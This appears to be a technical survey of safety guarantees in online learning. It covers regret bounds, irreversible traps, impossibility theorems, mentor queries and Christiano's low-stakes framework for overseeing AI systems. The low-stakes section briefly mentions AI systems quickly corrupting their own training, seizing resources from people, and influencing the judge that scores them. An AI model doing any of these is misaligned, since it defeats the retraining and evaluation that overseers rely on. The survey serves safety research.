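# Safety guarantees in online learning with unknown environments and black-box policies

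## The learning problem and what counts as a catastrophe

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies decisions made in sequence, where the learner has to act before it knows much and every action counts towards its score. A clinic that assigns each new patient to one of several treatments faces this problem, as does a website that picks an advertisement for each visitor. Neither has a training phase in which errors don't count. The theory goes back to work on clinical trials in the 1930s. It now includes many theorems that guarantee good performance in environments that the learner knows nothing about in advance. Some of them cover a learner that only chooses among ready-made policies (rules that map each situation to an action) and cannot see how they work.

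Almost all of these theorems concern average performance. A safety guarantee instead means that, with high probability, the learner will never cause irreparable damage. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try everything and keep what works, which is acceptable for choosing advertisements but much less so for controlling surgical robots.

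### Rounds, losses and regret

In each round of online learning, an input arrives, such as a patient's record, and the learner chooses an action. The action brings a loss, by convention a number between 0 and 1, and the learner then gets some feedback. The number of rounds, or horizon, is T.

Because the learner does not know where inputs and losses come from, theorists usually let an adversary choose them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every slot machine in every round. An oblivious adversary fixes all the payouts before play starts, while an adaptive adversary can set them in response to the gambler's earlier choices. This assumption is useful even when the world is not malicious, because a guarantee that holds in the worst case also holds in every milder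 one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives everyday examples of adaptation, such as a discount that wins a product lasting customers, or a news site whose choice of articles changes what its readers want to read.

An adversary can make every action bad, so no learner can promise a small total loss. What it can promise is a small regret, the gap between its own total loss and that of the best single policy in some comparison set:

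regret = (sum of the learner's losses over T rounds) − (sum of the best policy's losses over the same T rounds)

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. A learner whose regret grows like √T has an average regret per round of about 1/√T, which goes to zero as T grows.

The definition evaluates the comparison policy on the losses that arose while the *learner* was playing. This causes problems later, because an adaptive adversary might have chosen quite different losses if the comparison policy had been playing from the start.

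Feedback comes in two main forms. With full feedback, the learner sees after each round the loss that every available action would have produced. For example, an investor who buys one stock in the morning can read the prices of all the others in the evening. With bandit feedback (from "one-armed bandit", the slot machine), the learner sees only the loss of the action it took.

### Hedge and Exp3

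The standard algorithm for full feedback is Hedge. It starts by giving each of K policies a weight of 1. In every round, it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and does what that policy proposes. It then multiplies each policy's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the loss that the policy's proposal incurred or would have incurred, where ε is a small constant that depends on K and T. The weights of policies that keep doing badly shrink exponentially. The randomness is essential, because an adversary can predict a deterministic learner and make it lose in every round. For losses between 0 and 1, Slivkins proves that the expected regret of Hedge stays below 2√2 · √(T ln K). With 100 policies and a million rounds, this bound is about 6,070, or 0.006 per round.

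Exp3 is the counterpart for bandit feedback. It also draws policies at random and reweights them exponentially, but it has to estimate the losses it did not see. It divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that policy and enters zero for all the others. If it chooses a policy with probability 1/10, for example, it multiplies the observed loss by ten, which makes the estimate correct on average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a regret bound of √(2TK ln K) against an oblivious adversary, about 30,350 in the same example. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below √(TK)/20, so the Exp3 bound can be improved by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor.

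The Exp3 bound grows much faster with K than the Hedge bound. To bring regret down to 0.01 per round with 100 policies, the Hedge bound requires about 370,000 rounds and the Exp3 bound 9.2 million. With 10,000 policies, the figures are 740,000 and 1.8 billion. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* attributes the difference to whether the learner can score a policy without running it. A learner that can do this needs few extra rounds to handle a large set of policies, but one that can't has to try each policy. This is a problem for safety because Exp3 gives every policy some chance of running in every round and learns that a policy is dangerous by letting it act.

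All of these bounds assume that losses have a maximum, and they grow in proportion to it. Putta and Agrawal (2021), in *Scale-Free Adversarial Multi Armed Bandits*, explain that if losses can be as large as G, the bounds for both Hedge and Exp3 gain a factor of G, and both algorithms require the value of G in advance to set their learning rates. Newer algorithms don't require it, but their bounds still contain the factor. *Scale-free Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a bandit algorithm whose regret is of order G√(TK) with G unknown, which matches the lower bound. The factor is unavoidable because regret is measured in the same units as the losses, so counting losses in cents instead of dollars multiplies the regret by a hundred.

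Suppose that ordinary losses lie between 0 and 1 and a disaster causes a loss of a million. The Hedge bound in the example rises from 6,070 to about 6 billion, which allows about 6,000 disasters. The bound is smaller if disasters are naturally rare rather than chosen by an adversary. For losses that are independent from round to round, Slivkins replaces the maximum loss in the bound with the square root of the average squared loss, assuming this is known in advance. A loss of a million that occurs with probability one in a million then contributes a factor of about 1,000. The bound becomes roughly 7.4 million, or about seven disasters.

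### Irreparable harm

Assigning a catastrophe a very large loss does not fully capture it, because in a sum of losses a million good rounds can offset one very bad one. A catastrophe here means a harm that no later good performance can make up for, whatever its size. In the example of Plaut and colleagues, a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. An earlier paper from the same group, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), counts serious medical errors, discriminatory sentencing and attacks on critical infrastructure as catastrophes.

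A trap is the same idea in an environment with a state that the learner's actions can change. It is a state from which the learner cannot get back to good outcomes. Entering one need not hurt at the time. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing tells the learner beforehand which is which. (This is also the seed of the proof that no learner is safe in every environment.)

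Standard theory avoids the problem of traps in several ways. Some theorems assume that the learner can always get from any state to any other, and others assume that something resets it at intervals. A less obvious way is to measure regret along the learner's own path. A learner that has entered Hell then incurs no further regret, because every action available there is equally bad. To count the harm of entering Hell, Plaut and colleagues let the learner and the comparison policy start from the same state and then follow separate paths.

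To put survival into the objective, the 2024 paper reinterprets the payoff. Let μₜ be the probability that round t passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is then a product:

chance of survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Because each factor is conditional on survival so far, this holds whether or not the rounds are independent.

Now take a learner with an excellent record by the usual standard. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds it makes 1,000 mistakes, and the comparison policy makes none. Its regret is 0.001 per round. Suppose that each mistake is fatal with probability 1% and that all other rounds are harmless. Its chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. A thousand is the square root of a million, so this is also what a √T guarantee looks like in practice, and a longer run makes things worse:

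| Rounds (T) | Mistakes (√T) | Mistakes per round | Chance of survival at 1% per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The average improves tenfold with each row while survival collapses. A regret bound also doesn't limit *which* rounds go wrong. Arbital describes a predictor that competes with humans on total score and is superhuman at some trivial detail. It could gain a point for each trivial success, lose those points by being completely wrong whenever a decision matters, and still have acceptable regret against human predictors. Arbital calls this very unnatural behaviour, which seems right, but the guarantee does not exclude it.

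Safety therefore needs subconstant regret, meaning that total regret, and not only the average, has to go to zero as T grows. This compares the totals for whole runs of different lengths. Within a single run, total regret against a policy that never errs cannot shrink, because no round adds a negative amount. But a learner that knows it has a million rounds ahead can follow stricter rules than one with a thousand, so its total can be lower. In the example, a learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds survives with probability 99% only if each mistake has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fatal. In general, with √T mistakes, the probability that each is fatal has to fall faster than 1/√T.

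The rate of the bound matters more than whether the objective is a product or a sum. When the risks are small, one minus the product is close to the sum of the separate risks, and taking logarithms turns any product into a sum. The 2024 paper proves the same subconstant bound for both. It also mentions earlier work that proves only sublinear bounds for products of payoffs. With a sublinear bound, the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero, but the total may not.

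Two features of this objective make it harder than it looks. First, subconstant regret is still relative to a comparison policy. If that policy is itself almost sure to end in disaster, matching it is useless, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that an application with no nearly safe supervisor may be better not attempted. Second, the learner never observes μₜ. A clinic, for example, sees that a patient survived but not that the treatment had a 1% chance of killing them. A catastrophe would be the most informative event, but there may be no next round in which to use the information. Much of the literature therefore gives the learner a mentor, a supervisor who shows on request what they would do.

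### What a learner can know about a policy

Hedge and Exp3 use policies only by running them, but a learner with more access to the policies can do more. With the least access, it observes only the action a policy proposes for the current input. With more access, it can run the policy on inputs it chooses and study the answers before taking any risk. With full access, it can also read the policy's internals, such as the weights and activations of a neural network.

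In work on AI auditing, "black-box access" means the ability to choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses this definition. It defines white-box access as access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, with the freedom to retrain it, and grey-box access as anything partial in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares a black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component. This report uses "black box" slightly more broadly, for both policies that the learner can test on chosen inputs and policies of which it sees only the current proposal, because an online learner cannot always test a policy outside the real environment.

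Treating policies as black boxes does not weaken regret guarantees. Hedge uses only the losses of the proposals, and *Robust Online Learning* (2026) stresses that its guarantee holds for any set of experts, regardless of how they work internally. Exp3 does not need the proposals of policies it does not select. For safety, however, a policy's good record does not limit what it will propose for the next input, so a learner that cannot look inside the policy needs a further assumption to connect the two.

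### How hard a class of policies is to learn

Bounds that contain ln K don't help when the set of policies is infinite. Even a very simple set can be infinite, such as the policies "treat if the marker is above c", with one policy for each cutoff c between 0 and 1. For policies that give yes-or-no answers, two measures of complexity replace ln K.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the cutoff policies, because any one patient can get either answer, but no cutoff treats the patient with the lower marker and refuses the one with the higher marker. Now suppose an opponent picks inputs one at a time, after seeing the answers so far, and some policy in the class is right on every input. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force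 on the best deterministic learner. For a class of K policies, it is at most log₂ K.

It is infinite for the cutoff policies. The adversary presents the midpoint of the interval in which the cutoff could still lie, tosses a coin for the correct answer, keeps the half of the interval that fits, and repeats. Every learner is wrong half the time on average, even though some cutoff agrees with all the answers. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) uses this class to show how wide the gap is between learning from independent samples, which is easy, and learning against an unrestricted adversary, which is impossible.

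The attack works only because the adversary can aim at smaller and smaller intervals, which a smooth adversary cannot do. A smooth adversary chooses a distribution, and the input is drawn from it at random. The distribution can give any set of inputs at most 1/σ times the set's probability under a fixed reference distribution, often the uniform one. At σ = 1 the inputs are independent draws from the reference distribution, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary regains its full power. With σ = 0.01 and a uniform reference, an interval that twenty halvings have cut to a millionth of its length receives an input with probability at most about 0.0001. The adversary may still adapt to everything the learner has done. Results that assume smoothness do not cover an attacker who has found the one rare input on which a policy fails and sends it every time.

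A further assumption is realizability, which means that the hypotheses the learner considers include the true one. Depending on the setting, the true hypothesis is the real environment or the mentor's policy. In the second case, some policy the learner considers must predict the mentor perfectly, but the mentor may still perform poorly.

Together, these assumptions give the following rates. Those in the middle column hold up to logarithmic factors and come from *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021). Those in the right column come from Littlestone (1988) and Plaut et al. (2025).

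| Inputs chosen by | Regret without realizability | Mistakes with realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted adversary | √(T × Littlestone dimension) | at most the Littlestone dimension |
| Smooth adversary | √(T × VC dimension × log(1/σ)) | order of VC dimension × log T + 1/σ |
| Independent draws (σ = 1) | √(T × VC dimension) | order of VC dimension × log T |

Hedge can be used on a policy class with finite VC dimension because a finite list of policies approximates the class. If the VC dimension is d, at most (41/ε)ᵈ policies are enough to imitate every member of the class on all but a fraction ε of inputs under the uniform distribution. Plaut and colleagues run a version of Hedge over such a list. The list grows exponentially with d, so this is more a proof of what is possible than a practical algorithm. Block and colleagues offer faster algorithms, but their regret grows polynomially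 in 1/σ instead of logarithmically.

A learner can make far fewer mistakes under realizability, when one of the policies is perfect. With 100 policies and full feedback, a learner that discards each policy at its first error and follows the majority of the rest makes at most six mistakes, however long it runs. Slivkins also shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since for any number of policies K, some realizable problem forces on the order of log K mistakes. A learner that makes six mistakes survives with probability 94% if each is fatal with probability 1%, but it dies at the first if every mistake is fatal.

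## Why no learner is safe in every possible environment

A learner that initially knows nothing about its environment has to take some actions before it can tell what they do. If actions can have permanent effects, the learner may make a mistake it can't undo, and no learning algorithm can rule this out. The "Heaven or Hell" problem gives a short proof of this. Two further results show that the difficulty remains when the learner only has to meet a much weaker requirement, and when it can consult a perfect mentor.

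### Heaven or Hell

An early version of the argument appears in Hutter (2000), *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. There are two actions, A and B, and two possible environments. In the first environment, choosing A in round 1 leads to a reward of 1 in every round, and choosing B leads to a reward of 0 in every round. In the second environment it is the other way round. Nothing the learner does after round 1 makes any difference. (Work on traps usually counts rewards, where more is better, instead of losses.)

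Let p be the probability that the learner chooses A in round 1. The learner has no observations yet, so p is the same in both environments. It ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. In that environment, the learner's expected reward over T rounds is at most T/2, while a policy that makes the right choice collects T. The regret is therefore at least T/2, which is not sublinear.

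A deterministic learner is certain to fail in one of the two environments. A learner that chooses by tossing a fair coin fails with probability 1/2 in each, and no learner can do better in the worst case. Hedge and Exp3 also randomize, but they do so over many rounds, each with a small possible loss, whereas here a single toss determines whether the learner fails.

The worst-case risk grows with the number of actions and the number of forks. If only one of ten actions leads to Heaven, some environment sends the learner to Hell with probability at least 90%. If the learner must pass ten forks, each with two actions and its own hidden correct one, its worst-case chance of passing them all is at most 1 in 1,024, because passing one fork gives it no information about the next.

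The proof applies only to a learner that must be ready for both environments. A learner with good reason to think the first is 99 times as likely as the second can choose A and accept a 1% risk, but it can't have a guarantee that holds in both environments.

### Regret inside a trap

Hutter responded by proposing a different performance measure. It compares the learner with an ideal agent on the history that the learner itself has produced, and counts the decisions on which they differ. The fatal choice in Heaven or Hell then counts as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards. Hutter considered this fairer because nobody should be blamed too much for one wrong decision made with too little information.

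That view of blame is reasonable, but it makes the measure useless for safety. Suppose a learner enters Hell in the first of a million rounds, and both actions give the same reward in that round. Hutter's count is one, and regret along the learner's own path is zero. With separate paths, as in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, regret is 999,999.

### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, built the same leniency into a formal definition. The value of a policy at some point in time is a weighted average of all the rewards it will collect from then on, with distant rewards counting for less. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, the following gap goes to zero as the rounds go by:

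gap = (best achievable value from the learner's present history) − (value of the learner's own policy from that history)

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all rounds so far goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare.

Both versions start from the learner's current situation. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, and they describe this as a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

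Even so, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, at least if a program can also compute how the learner discounts future rewards.

The proof again uses two environments that the learner can't tell apart. In the first, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and the action "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal learner must stop making long runs of "down" after some round, because its value just before each run would be well below 1/2. The second environment is identical up to that round, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The learner never makes such a run, so it never discovers this reward, and its value is at most 1/2, while the best policy would get at least 3/4.

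Random exploration gets around this obstacle. If a learner explores with probability 1/t in round t, the expected loss from exploring in a given round goes to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the learner keeps exploring forever. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses random exploration to construct a learner called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The paper proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance events, as long as it doesn't become more and more farsighted.

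### Why enough exploration leads to a trap

A year later, the same authors proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) that for any event (including the learner's own destruction), a strongly asymptotically optimal learner will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever. A learner already in heaven would have nothing to gain from exploring. In the proof, an event remains accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

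If a robot passes an open stairwell every day and never drives over the edge, there is a computable environment in which it is not asymptotically optimal. That environment matches the real one except that driving over the edge brings the maximum reward forever after. The robot never drives over the edge, so the two environments look the same to it and it behaves the same way in both. In the imaginary environment, it could get a value of 1 on any day by driving over the edge, but its actual behavior has a lower value, and the gap doesn't go to zero.

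If the robot tries ten times, survives and then gives up, the same argument applies to an environment where the eleventh attempt would have succeeded. The robot therefore has to keep trying for as long as it can. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, and this chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

A learner that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments can't dismiss a possibility because it is unlikely, even one as absurd as the lucky stairwell. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it and may have been missing out since, but an asymptotically optimal learner would have to settle the question.

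The robot also escapes destruction if the stairwell becomes inaccessible, for example because someone fences it off. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of access to destruction "incapacitation", which sounds too strong for a fenced-off stairwell. The term makes more sense when the event is destruction by any means, since an agent with no way left to destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too. For weakly optimal learners, the slightly weaker conclusion is that either the event happens or the opportunities to cause it no longer recur with a positive long-run frequency.

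The theorem has no timescale, so it holds even for a learner that explores so rarely that it outlasts any use people have for it. The theorem is important because asymptotic optimality, a weak requirement, is enough to doom the learner. It only requires the learner to eventually do as well as is possible from its current situation. Sublinear regret requires more when the comparison policy follows its own path, because the learner must then do about as well as was possible from the beginning.

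A learner can avoid this fate by giving up on optimality in every environment. AIXI, an idealized agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment and maximizes its expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever. At the start, trying that action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so exploring is worthwhile. If the action still gives 0 in round 100, the probability that it always will rises to 102/103. Another try would then have an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps choosing the certain 1/2. It may miss a permanent improvement,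 but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their theorem.

### A perfect mentor is not enough

In Heaven or Hell, the learner has nobody to ask. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the learner a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, and they also make the rest of the problem easy. There are two actions, and each input is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An action's risk differs between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. The learner may even know L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

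The learner can query the mentor only a sublinear number of times, so the share of rounds in which it asks goes to zero. The mentor's answers are its only feedback.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, minus the learner's. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that the worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows, for every learner whose number of queries grows sublinearly in T. So in some environments, the learner is almost certain to have a catastrophe even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

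The construction has three steps:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into f sections of equal width.
2. Toss a coin for each section to decide which of the two actions is correct there. The correct action carries no risk, and the mentor always takes it.
3. Make the wrong action as dangerous as gradual change permits. Its risk is zero at both ends of the section and rises in a straight line to L/(2f) in the middle.

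Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so the correct action can switch from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. The learner therefore learns nothing about other sections by querying in one. In a section where it has never queried, it has to guess, and averaged over the coin tosses it is wrong half the time. If the learner does badly on average over all patterns, it must do at least that badly on one of them.

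Now let L = 1, T = 1,000,000 and f = 10,000. The wrong action has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average over a section. Since a guess is wrong half the time, guessing carries an average risk of 1/(8f), or 1 in 80,000, per round. Over a million rounds these risks add up to 12.5, so the chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or 1 in 268,000.

This calculation assumes that the learner guesses in every round. A learner that makes 1,000 queries can know the correct action in up to a tenth of the sections, which raises its chance of survival to about one in 77,000. The published proof uses cruder estimates that are easier to make rigorous. With these numbers, it shows only that the chance of survival is at most about 68%, but this bound also goes to zero as T grows.

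The number of sections has to be chosen with care. If there are too few, the learner can ask once in each and know everything. If there are too many, each section is so narrow that a wrong action has no room to become dangerous. The following table applies the same calculation to a learner with 1,000 queries in a million rounds, again with L = 1:

| Sections (f) | Share of sections the learner can know | Sum of risks | Chance of survival |
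|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 0 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1/2 | 31.25 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1/10 | 11.25 | 0.00001 |
| 100,000 | 1/100 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With f = T, even a learner that made the wrong choice at the most dangerous point in every round would survive with probability close to e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. For regret to approach 1, f has to grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T, which is possible whenever the number of queries is sublinear in T. Plaut and colleagues essentially set f to the square root of the product of T and the number of queries, which is about 31,600 in this example.

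The environment in the proof is divided into more sections as T grows. If the number of sections were fixed, a learner could eventually ask the mentor once in each and still ask in a vanishing share of rounds. The theorem therefore shows that no learner with sublinear queries can be safe in every world, however complicated, but not that a learner will fail in any particular world. In the terms of the previous section, the possible mentor policies have a VC dimension of f, because every pattern of answers across the sections can occur, and this dimension grows without limit.

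### Assumptions that escape the theorems

Theoretical work most often avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every error. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption differs from the usual simplifications in theoretical work. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because it ignores traps.

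Prior knowledge can also get around this problem by helping the learner tell the two actions apart. It might be an exact list of forbidden actions or a probability for each possible environment. But the resulting behaviour is only as good as the knowledge. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. The prior assigns a high probability to an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. With one choice of numbers, the agent is 99% sure of this and never departs from the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 1% of the maximum reward. Because it never departs, it never sees evidence that the belief is false. The prior prevents reckless exploration, but it also keeps the agent following the policy even if the policy is dangerous.

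A known safe action, such as doing nothing, lets the learner avoid catastrophe but doesn't guarantee good performance. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows this with another pair of environments. In each round, the learner can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

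Suppose T = 1,000, L = 1 and every input lies at distance 1,000 from the familiar one. Committing always has a payoff of 1 in the good environment and −999 in the bad one. Abstaining reveals nothing about which environment the learner is in. If both are equally likely, the expected regret is at least 499.5 for a learner that ever commits and 500 for one that never does. To do better, a learner needs some inputs close enough to the familiar one that committing risks only a small loss.

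A mentor provides information about actions the learner hasn't tried, but Theorem 4.1 shows that safety also requires a limit on how complex the mentor's policy can be. A simple policy is not enough by itself. In a further theorem, Plaut and colleagues drop the assumption that risk changes gradually and let every departure from the mentor's action be fatal. The mentor takes one action inside a single hidden interval and the other action everywhere else, so the policy class has a VC dimension of only 2. With 1,000 queries and 10,000 places where the interval could be, the learner has at most a 10% chance of finding it by asking. If it doesn't, it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake inside the interval eventually.

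Local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, rules out this last example. If the mentor always takes the safest action, the assumption holds whenever risk changes gradually across situations. Plaut and colleagues combine this assumption with a mentor and a policy class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and obtain subconstant regret with a sublinear number of queries.

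## Guarantees on average performance when single mistakes are cheap

Heaven or Hell is dangerous because a single action decides everything that follows. If no single decision can lose more than a tiny part of what is at stake, an ordinary √T regret bound is already a useful safety guarantee. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano develops this idea in several essays, for systems that learn well but whose workings nobody fully understands.

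### Why an online guarantee

Christiano's essay on Arbital compares two kinds of guarantee for a learner. A batch guarantee covers new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Christiano thinks this kind is more or less impossible to use rigorously, because the inputs a system receives after training normally differ from the ones it trained on. An online guarantee, such as the regret bounds for Hedge and Exp3, covers any sequence of inputs, and he considers it almost as easy to achieve.

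These guarantees hold only while the learner keeps learning. *Handling adversarial errors* (Christiano, 2016) gives the example of a system that trains for a month and is then deployed as a frozen copy. Online guarantees don't apply to the copy. If the world differs from the training data in some respect, the copy may make the same mistake over and over, because nothing corrects it.

The guarantee is also ambiguous when the learner's actions affect the people who score them. In one version, the score that each possible action would get in a round is fixed beforehand, and the learner has to do well by those scores. In the other, an action may change the judge's mind and therefore the scores, and the learner has to account for this. Christiano finds the first version easier to achieve and probably more useful for controlling AI. A likely reason is that the second rewards a learner for influencing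 its judge.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Christiano described a low-stakes setting in which an online guarantee would be enough. Stakes are low if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Among other things, this requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, since retraining would come too late to stop them.

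Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use this setting as the basis for a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe. The definition has three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can cost.
- k is the retraining delay. The system can learn from everything up to round t before it makes its decision in round t + k.
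- T is the number of decisions.

The target is a total value within O(ρk√T), or at most a constant times ρk√T, of what an aligned system (one that does what its designers intend) would have achieved. This guarantee is relative to the aligned system's performance and doesn't explicitly limit average harm. It also requires ρ to be finite, so it can't cover unlimited losses unless something caps the extreme ones.

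The loss from a decision includes its delayed effects. It is the difference between the total value a better decision would have led to and the total value if the system makes this decision and then behaves perfectly in every later round. Christiano's measure therefore includes all the value lost by entering a trap, and a choice like the one in Heaven or Hell makes ρ enormous and the bound useless.

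Now suppose that one decision can cost at most a millionth of the total value and that the system makes a million decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound depends on the delay like this:

| Delay (k) | Most damage before retraining (ρk) | Bound on total loss (ρk√T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

With a delay of k = 1,000, the bound allows all the value at stake to be lost, although a thousand decisions can destroy only 0.1% of it. A longer deployment helps if the value at stake grows with it. With 100 million decisions and the same amount at stake in each, the bound for the same delay falls to 10% of the new total.

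### From total loss to a sum over rounds

Regret bounds apply to a sum of losses, one for each round. The value of a long deployment doesn't obviously have that form, because each decision changes the situations in which later ones arise. Christiano's measure of cost solves this problem. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total value if the system outputs y in round t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let yₜ be the system's actual output, and y*ₜ the output that an aligned system would have given in the same situation. If an aligned system takes over after yₜ, its first output is y*ₜ₊₁, so

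Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ)

The shortfall over the whole run is U₁(y*₁), the value of aligned decisions throughout, minus U_T(y_T), the value the system actually achieves. By the equation above, neighbouring terms cancel like the sections of a folding telescope, and the shortfall becomes

[U₁(y*₁) − U₁(y₁)] + [U₂(y*₂) − U₂(y₂)] + … + [U_T(y*_T) − U_T(y_T)]

For example, suppose that three aligned decisions would be worth 100. After the system's first decision, an aligned successor could still reach 98. The second decision leaves that value unchanged, and the third lowers it to 95. The losses per round are 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the total shortfall of 5.

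This step is exact in expectation. Since no bracket exceeds ρ, what remains is online learning with bounded losses.

Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on recent data. The next step requires this loss to be convex, meaning that its graph over the parameters is bowl-shaped. The slope at the current point then limits how much better any other parameters could be, and theorists can use this limit to prove that the regret of SGD against any fixed model grows no faster than √T. If the aligned model is fixed and the loss is convex, Christiano's target follows.

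In the convex case, this can be improved by running k learners in rotation, so that each makes every kth decision and receives its feedback before its next turn. Each learner has a regret of about ρ√(T/k) over its T/k rounds, for a total of about ρ√(kT). At k = 1,000 this is about 3% of the total value instead of 100%, so the last row of the table overstates the regret, at least where the theory applies.

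For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the √T bound is a conjecture. Christiano expects something like it to hold anyway. He argues that SGD's failure to find the best parameters handicaps both aligned and unaligned models, so the comparison should be with the best model that training can find. The experiments he knew of also seemed broadly consistent with such a bound. One reader replied that the comparison should be with whatever people would use instead of the AI system, which might be a human expert. For safety, the reader seems to be right, because a mistake that a doctor would have avoided harms the patient even if every trainable model would have made it.

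The argument has another gap, which matters more in what follows. It assumes that the trainer can compute Uₜ, and nobody can, because whether a decision was right may depend on facts that emerge years later. Buhl and colleagues add a term for an objective under which the trained system still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases:

total loss = O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

In the example with k = 10, an error rate of 1% adds up to another 1% of the total value. If the same value depended on a hundred times as many decisions, each worth a hundredth as much, the first term would shrink from 1% to 0.1% and the second would stay the same. Training for longer on the same objective doesn't remove the second term.

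### Serious failures within the bound

Even with a perfect objective, a learner can meet its bound and still get important predictions wrong, because trivial successes can offset those errors. Suppose it makes a million predictions and beats people by 20,000 points on some detail that looks random to them. If it gets all 5,000 important predictions wrong, it is still 15,000 points ahead.

Christiano addresses this by comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as any strategy a person could carry out with the predictor's advice. One of these follows the predictor except on the important decisions, which it leaves to ordinary human judgement. If people get those right, the modified strategy scores 5,000 points more than the predictor. A predictor whose regret against this strategy is at most √T, or 1,000, can therefore get at most 1,000 of the important predictions wrong.

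This improvement helps only when the important decisions outnumber the permitted regret. If just 500 of the million predictions matter, the predictor may still fail on all of them. Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying".

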